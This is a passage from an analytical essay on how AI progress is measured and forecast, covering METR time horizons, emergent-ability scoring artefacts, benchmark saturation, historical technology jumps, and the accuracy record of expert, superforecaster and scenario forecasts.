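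The loyalty of a few talented researchers would have been no better a guide. In a 1996 textbook, the philosopher Andy Clark named three main approaches to AI: symbolic programs, neural networks and artificial life, which borrowed ideas such as evolution and self-reproduction from biology. Artificial life also had committed supporters, but it faded as a unifying science. Cyc's developers could say that their system needed more knowledge, much as LeCun said that his needed more data.

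A better test would have been to supply more data and measure how much each method improved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an SVM trained on 1,000 examples makes errors on 10 percent of new cases and a neural network on 16 percent. With 10,000 examples, the figures are 8 percent and 9.6 percent. A reviewer comparing only final scores would reject the network both times. But ten times as much data has cut the SVM's errors by a fifth and the network's by two fifths. If those rates continued, the network would be ahead at 100,000 examples, with errors on 5.8 percent of new cases compared with the SVM's 6.4 percent.

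Two points are too few to establish a trend, so the rates might not continue. But the experiment does address what Papert and LeCun disagreed about. Papert had predicted that networks would scale badly, while LeCun blamed a shortage of data, so they should have expected different curves. Researchers later made this kind of measurement routinely, in their work on what they call scaling laws.

In 2005 the test would have been expensive for images, because ImageNet did not exist and someone would have had to label the photographs. It would also have needed one of the few laboratories that could train a deep network, since a poor result from any other might only have shown a lack of skill. A funder who couldn't afford the test could have done roughly what CIFAR did and supported a small group without waiting for proof. Judging whether that is a good policy in general would require counting the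 other small groups that were funded just as patiently and produced nothing.

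## Why steady improvement is seen as a sudden jump

AlexNet's win in 2012 looked like a leap, although neural networks had been improving since the 1980s. People can miss years of progress when the measure they watch hardly moves at first.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

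| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |

Someone who tries the system when it gets 90 percent of steps right, and again at 95 percent, sees it fail the full task almost every time and may conclude that it isn't improving. At 99 percent it usually succeeds. The change is less surprising if we count mistakes, which fell from ten in a hundred steps to five and then to one. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a system has an even chance of completing without a mistake, from 34 at a 2 percent error rate to 69 at 1 percent.

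Learning to repair mistakes has the same effect. A system that gets 95 percent of steps right and then fixes four out of five of its mistakes ends up with 99 percent right. Its success rate on the whole task rises from 7.7 to 60.5 percent, though it is no better at getting a step right the first time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the American non-profit METR, attributed AI's growing ability to finish long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes.

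Real failures are less random than the formula assumes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent were equally likely to fail at every step, most tasks of similar length would have mixed results. Some of the tasks probably contain a step that GPT-5 can't do at all, and a later model that can do that step could suddenly complete all of them.

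### Doubling at a constant rate

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR pays specialists to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and times them. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 50 percent success. A two-hour horizon indicates how difficult the tasks are, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

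METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gave these estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

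METR calculated that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At these rates, it would grow by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively.

Even progress at a constant rate seems sudden to someone waiting for it to cross a threshold. Suppose the horizon starts at 4 minutes and doubles every four months, and an employer cares only about jobs that take a 40-hour week. After one year the horizon is 32 minutes, about 1 percent of the week. After two years it is a little over four hours, or 11 percent. After three years it is 34 hours, or 85 percent. The employer sees little progress for two years and then sees most of the gap close in the third, though the doubling time never changed.

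The measured rate depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57 percent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

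Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased. If people with more practice would finish every task in half the time, all the horizons would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error confined to the long tasks would distort the doubling time, because it would raise the recent horizons but not the early ones.

The estimates are least reliable for the strongest models. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the strongest models failed. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was estimated at 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader two months earlier. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent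 acceleration could have been a statistical artefact. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that correcting a mistake in the analysis in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected older ones less. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. The models did much worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according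 to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Records from inside companies also show shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures like these to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as the agents improve. But a few hours is so far short of a working week that Naam is probably right about the length of the horizon. His evidence is weaker on how fast AI is improving, since a success rate that doubles in seven months is also fast progress.

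### How people extend a growing series

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria tested how well people extrapolate exponential growth. They showed people a short series of numbers or a graph, described as a yearly index of pollution, and asked them to estimate a later value intuitively. In a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 five years later.

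Most people guessed far too low. It was not unusual for two thirds of them to answer below a tenth of the correct value. The faster the series grew, the worse they did. Wagenaar and Sagaria could describe the answers with a formula in which people underestimate the growth rate, then partly compensate by multiplying the result by a constant. Neither explaining exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved people's answers.

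This helps explain why the public is surprised, but it explains less about specialists, who don't have to rely on intuition. They can plot the series on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same space and steady growth is a straight line. On that scale, however, an increase from 4 minutes to 8 looks as large as an increase from 20 hours to 40, though only the second would change how a company assigns its work.

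### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply from that size.

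Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced the jumps. An addition problem with a five-digit answer usually earns a point only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right half the time, and its errors are independent, it scores 3 percent. At 80 percent per digit it scores 33 percent, and at 95 percent it scores 77 percent. The same arithmetic applies to the steps in the 50-step task.

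Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored the GPT-3 models' answers by how many symbols were wrong, and the sharp rise became a smooth one. They also found that some scores of zero came from asking too few questions. A model that is right 3 percent of the time has about an even chance of getting every question wrong on a 20-question test. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other required choosing the best option in a multiple-choice question. The team also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing a sufficiently strict score.

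Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that on several tasks the models' prediction error improved before their scores did. But they doubted that strict scoring fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a sequence of parts right.

Schaeffer's argument about the cause of many jumps is convincing, but the jumps still matter. An accountant can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct, so she cares about the rise in exact answers. To warn her of that rise, a forecaster needs a measure that improves smoothly across small models and a reliable way to predict a larger model's exact-answer score from it.

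The conversion has turned out to be hard. In a 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer and a larger team studied multiple-choice tests, where a model scores only if it gives the right option a higher probability than every wrong one. Predicting the score therefore means forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too, and these change with model size in ways that are hard to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published data on how task performance changes as models grow. They found a predictable pattern in only 39 percent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. So researchers can often show afterwards that a jump had a gradual cause, but in most cases they could not have predicted when it would come.

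### Tests that start near zero and soon run out

A benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty. Systems below that range score near zero, and systems above it score near 100 percent, at which point researchers call the benchmark saturated. If a system's ability rises by the same amount each year and the questions are all about equally hard, its scores in five successive years could be 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent, following a standard logistic curve. The steady improvement then looks like a breakthrough in the middle years and stagnation in the last.

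In July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best model at the time scored about 5 percent on the original 50 problems. Epoch found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the corrected Tier 4 in September, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

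The 5 percent and 97.6 percent scores come from different sets of problems, and errors in the first set may have lowered early scores. But those errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if they had made it impossible to get credit for 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems, a score of 5 percent overall would mean only about 9 percent on the rest.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive environments in which the player must work out the rules. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI models scored about half a percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which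 used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. A graph that went from 30.2 to 99.9 percent would therefore include the effect of changing the harness in what looked like six weeks of progress.

The like-for-like scores look steadier when converted to odds. If we treat each score as a chance of success, the odds rose about 86-fold from Opus 4.6 (released in February) to Opus 5, slightly more than doubling each month. They then rose about fourfold from Opus 5 to Astra, slightly less than tripling each month. Three results from two companies are too few to establish a trend, but they are compatible with fast, fairly regular progress through the range where the test is sensitive.

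New benchmarks then replace the saturated ones, which interrupts the record of scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Language models mostly drafted this RAND report, and people checked it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example of what is lost. Someone in 2013 could have estimated 2015 speech recognition scores from past ones, but could not have foreseen from them that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

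### Whether real jumps occur

None of this rules out real jumps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for them in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the energy of explosives.

The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. If the next record, five years later, is 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the jump is worth 95 years. They called a jump of at least 10 years substantial and one of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if they judged, subjectively, that the earlier trend was clear enough that the jump could not plausibly be a continuation of it.

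Grace (2020) found 88 substantial jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced these 14, including the first nuclear weapons, which brought about 7,000 years' worth of progress in energy per weight of explosive. Another five events caused robust jumps equal to 10 to 100 years of progress.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained a large robust jump. The rate for technology in general is probably much lower, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps. The results also depend on the curve fitted to past data. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress against a linear or exponential trend, but none against a curve that steepens more quickly.

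Neither of the two AI cases showed a substantial jump. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet didn't make a jump of that size either, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with. AlexNet's lead of about ten points could have counted as a ten-year jump only if error rates had previously been falling by less than about a point a year.

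AlexNet could still have begun a take-off, because a trend can get steeper without a large jump. AI Impacts found that the yearly increase in the land speed record grew from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, while the largest single jump equalled 25 years of progress at the previous rate. Someone trying to detect a take-off may therefore learn more from a lasting change in the rate of progress than from the size of any one advance.

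### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch's Capabilities Index is meant to get around saturation by combining many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, which is possible because some models took several of the tests. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A more recent estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On these figures, progress sped up once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since.

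Anthropic's version of the index suggests a second change. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

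A single jump and a change of pace can look alike for a while. Suppose an index has been rising by 1 point a month. If it jumps by 6 points and then continues at the old rate, it is 12 points higher after six months. If its rate doubles instead, the gain is also 12 points. After a year the gains are 18 and 24 points, but an analyst who has to decide at six months can't tell from the total which change occurred.

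In Anthropic's case the possible jump is Claude Mythos, a larger model from the spring of 2026. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. This still implies some acceleration, but less than METR's headline figure. Outsiders can't take the argument much further, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

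### When a trend will bend

Nothing grows exponentially for ever, but the shape of the curve doesn't show where the limit is, because growth towards a ceiling looks almost exactly like growth without one until the ceiling is near. The table compares three quantities that start at 1 and at first double every period.

| Periods elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
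| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 24,681 | 970 |

After five periods, the quantity that will soon level off is only 3 percent behind the one that never will. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 could have been wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so a 3 percent difference would be undetectable. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a curve with a ceiling to its horizons, which is that small changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings.

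Upward bends are just as hard to predict. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from January 2026, when the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February.

Predicting a bend in a curve requires a reason from outside the curve. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that horizons would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A company can easily multiply its spending on a method tenfold when the method takes 2 percent of the budget, but when it takes half, the whole budget has to grow. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 shows no such slowdown so far, though the prediction also covers 2027.

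METR looked for limits of this kind at Anthropic. Infobae reports that METR found no evidence of a serious obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It also reports that METR was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review.

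## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

METR had good reason to be unsure about the next 12 months, because forecasters have been badly wrong about AI even one year ahead, sometimes expecting too much progress and sometimes too little. A forecast can be scored only if it has a date, a number and an agreed way of deciding what happened, and few statements about AI have all three. Most of the record from before 2019 consists of remarks that someone later chose to quote. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

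### Early optimism

In his 2016 review *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation, concluded that hype about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how much hype the famous quotations imply. He found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about useful expert systems.

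A survey from the end of that first period supports him. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would be as intelligent as a human adult. Their answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. By then, at least, only a minority shared Herbert Simon's confidence.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' dates were similar to non-experts', which suggested that expertise did not improve the predictions.

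Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in 2016 that the public database did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person arrived at a prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". They agreed that there had been an error. Their data therefore can't show whether experts predict AI progress better than non-experts.

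The cluster of forecasts at 15 to 25 years ahead does not depend on that column. It looks suspicious because if people predict for decades that human-level AI is 20 years away, most of them must be wrong. But people who expected it in 150 years had little reason to publish a date, so the collection probably makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

### Go

In 2014 the best programs for the board game Go played like strong amateurs. Rémi Coulom, who had written one of them, told *Wired* that a program might beat a top professional on equal terms in about ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his book *Superintelligence* that Go programs had been improving by about one dan, a step on the ranking scale, each year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

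In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. The win came about eight years earlier than forecast. DeepMind had trained neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, so the program could ignore most possible sequences of moves. AlphaGo also used far more hardware than its predecessors. The standard multi-machine version DeepMind described in January 2016 ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors.

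Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2016 that AlphaGo was less surprising after accounting for the hardware and effort behind it. That is a fair defence of trend lines in general, but it would not have helped much in 2014, when a forecaster would have had to guess that a rich company was about to take up the problem. Two published guesses are also little evidence of how accurate forecasts have been, and people remember these two because they were wrong.

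### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for forecasts on four benchmarks. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate probabilities.

For June 2022, the forecasters predicted a score of 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the result was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, they predicted 57.1 percent and the result was 67.5 percent. Both results were above the ranges they had considered 90 percent likely. Their forecasts were closer on the other two benchmarks. They predicted 73.0 percent for recognising actions in videos, and the result was 75.3 percent. They overestimated only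 the score for recognising images altered to fool the program, where they predicted 70.4 percent and the result was 66.6 percent.

The size of the MATH error was partly luck. The 50.3 percent score came from Google's Minerva model, in a paper published on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If Google had published a day later, the best score would still have been about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. But the forecasters would still have been badly wrong about when a model would score above 50 percent, which they had not expected until 2025.

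The Hypermind forecasters also had little reason to work hard, since prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software sometimes limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the 2026 MATH score. Samotsvety had no limit on its ranges, and it gave only about a one in four chance that even the 2026 score would be above 50.3 percent.

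Retellings of the contest disagree about whether professional forecasters or AI researchers did worse. In 2022 Steinhardt thought the typical researcher would have done worse, but researchers had not registered forecasts, so he was judging from conversations and his own surprise. A year later he could compare written forecasts, and among these the professional forecasters did worst. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked himself and Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, roughly level at the top. Next came the AI experts from a separate 2022 tournament, and then that tournament's superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in earlier contests. Hypermind's forecasters came last.

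In July 2022, the median forecast on the forecasting platform Hypermind was that the best score on the MMLU benchmark would be 72.5 percent by June 2023. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt publicly called that too low at the time, and GPT-4 went on to score 86.4 percent. The result on the MATH benchmark was 69.6 percent, and Steinhardt thought Hypermind had forecast it better than he had.

Two benchmarks are limited evidence for ranking forecasters. The other tournament had asked about 2024, so Steinhardt could compare its forecasts only with Metaculus's forecasts for that year. The experts who entered may also have been better informed than the ones he had met in hallways, but one participant in both contests commented under Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public.

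### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By the time the institute wrote *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute calculated what probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

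| What happened | AI experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An outcome with a probability of 21 percent is not very surprising by itself, and the four outcomes in the table were closely related. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to be wrong about all four, so the forecasts were closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the experts' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000.

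The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

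The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their optimism made their forecasts more accurate on AI, which advanced quickly, but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, which didn't. The experts may therefore have scored better on AI because they were optimistic about technology in general rather than because they knew AI well, though two fields are too few to tell.

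### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast AI performance on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

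This example is weaker than it looks. A reader pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model that solves 14 percent of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. The question also counts the best score that any model gets on any version of the test, which makes a high score by luck more likely. The reader added that before the survey, the four leading models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them.

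The panel's forecasts of time horizons are better evidence. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos with an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

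The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, close to the average METR had measured since 2019. At the faster rate METR had measured since 2023 for the 50 percent horizon, their forecast would have been almost six hours. So most of the panel seem to have extended something like the old trend, despite several years of faster growth.

Researchers can also be too quick to decide that their forecasts have failed. The blog post *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The author decided over the summer that the prediction had failed, but when she went back to grade it, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

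### Whether a trend line does better

The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

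Extrapolating a trend has also worked well on at least one AI question. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts of world events with people's. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, it extended the trend in scores and projected parity with superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95 percent range from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Parity here means that the scores are statistically indistinguishable, which is easier to reach when the data are noisy. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but until recently he doubted that language models could forecast this well.

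Go shows that the method fails when something outside the trend changes. A more elaborate model can also fail because one of its inputs is wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the growth of computing power, spending and the efficiency of training methods to estimate when AI would transform the economy. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, but had estimated that methods would improve by 30 percent a year when the actual rate was closer to 200 percent. Over five years, 30 percent annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200 percent multiplies it by 243. Cotra had said she was least sure of her estimate for methods.

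### Self-driving cars and radiologists

The well-known forecasts that were too optimistic are mostly about the use of AI in the real world. In August 2016, Ford announced that it would have fully autonomous vehicles operating at high volume in a ride service in 2021. It missed that target, and in October 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing the technology. Ford's chief executive said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off.

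Driverless taxis did arrive, though later and on a smaller scale than forecast, so anyone who said in 2016 that they would never work was also wrong. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. By the spring of 2025 it was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities.

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", but added that it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in radiology, as Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress*. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant image analysis, and that he had been wrong about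 the timing but not the direction.

Hinton could have been right about image analysis and still have given medical students bad advice, because the need for radiologists depends on more than how well software reads scans. Radiologists spend much of their time on other work, such as advising colleagues and talking to patients, and hospitals may order more scans when each one takes less time to read. Regulators and insurers also have to accept a program before it can replace anyone.

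Both examples come from a biased sample. Ford's prediction was also a message to investors and customers, and journalists repeat Hinton's remark because it was so visibly wrong. Nobody seems to have collected all the forecasts companies and researchers made in 2016 about putting AI to use.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades every prediction it makes. By its own count, 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. That 48 percent success rate could be excellent or poor, depending on how unlikely the predictions were. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), written by an outside reader, grades *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027. The scorecard rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track and one, that open-source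 models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four were still open or too early to grade.

### Two sets of forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers around the end of 2024 to forecast the following year. The 421 people who answered were mostly early in their careers and unusually confident about AI. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

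Forecasters did well at predicting AI's benchmark scores for 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. They were almost as close on RE-Bench, which compares AI with human experts on machine-learning problems. They underestimated progress on OSWorld, a test of using a computer (forecast 60 percent, result 72.6), and on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges (forecast 62, result 82). They overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, where they expected 88 percent and the best model scored 80.9.

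The survey's respondents made larger errors on questions that weren't about benchmarks, guessing too low on some and too high on others. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by December 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting point of $4.7 billion, though Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

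In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small American research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and create superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group assessed its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, about eight months of progress in the scenario takes 12 months in reality.

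The estimate depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project first averaged the predictions within each category, such as revenue or benchmarks, and then combined the categories. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75 percent and the median 84 percent. The group prefers its category-based estimate, which is lower, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would dominate an equally weighted average.

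The scenario predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Its revenue forecast for the leading company was slightly too low, at $18 billion, when OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

Both groups of forecasters may look too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified scores partly because the benchmark is flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59 percent of those, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A capable model that had never seen the problems could therefore have stalled not far above 80 percent.

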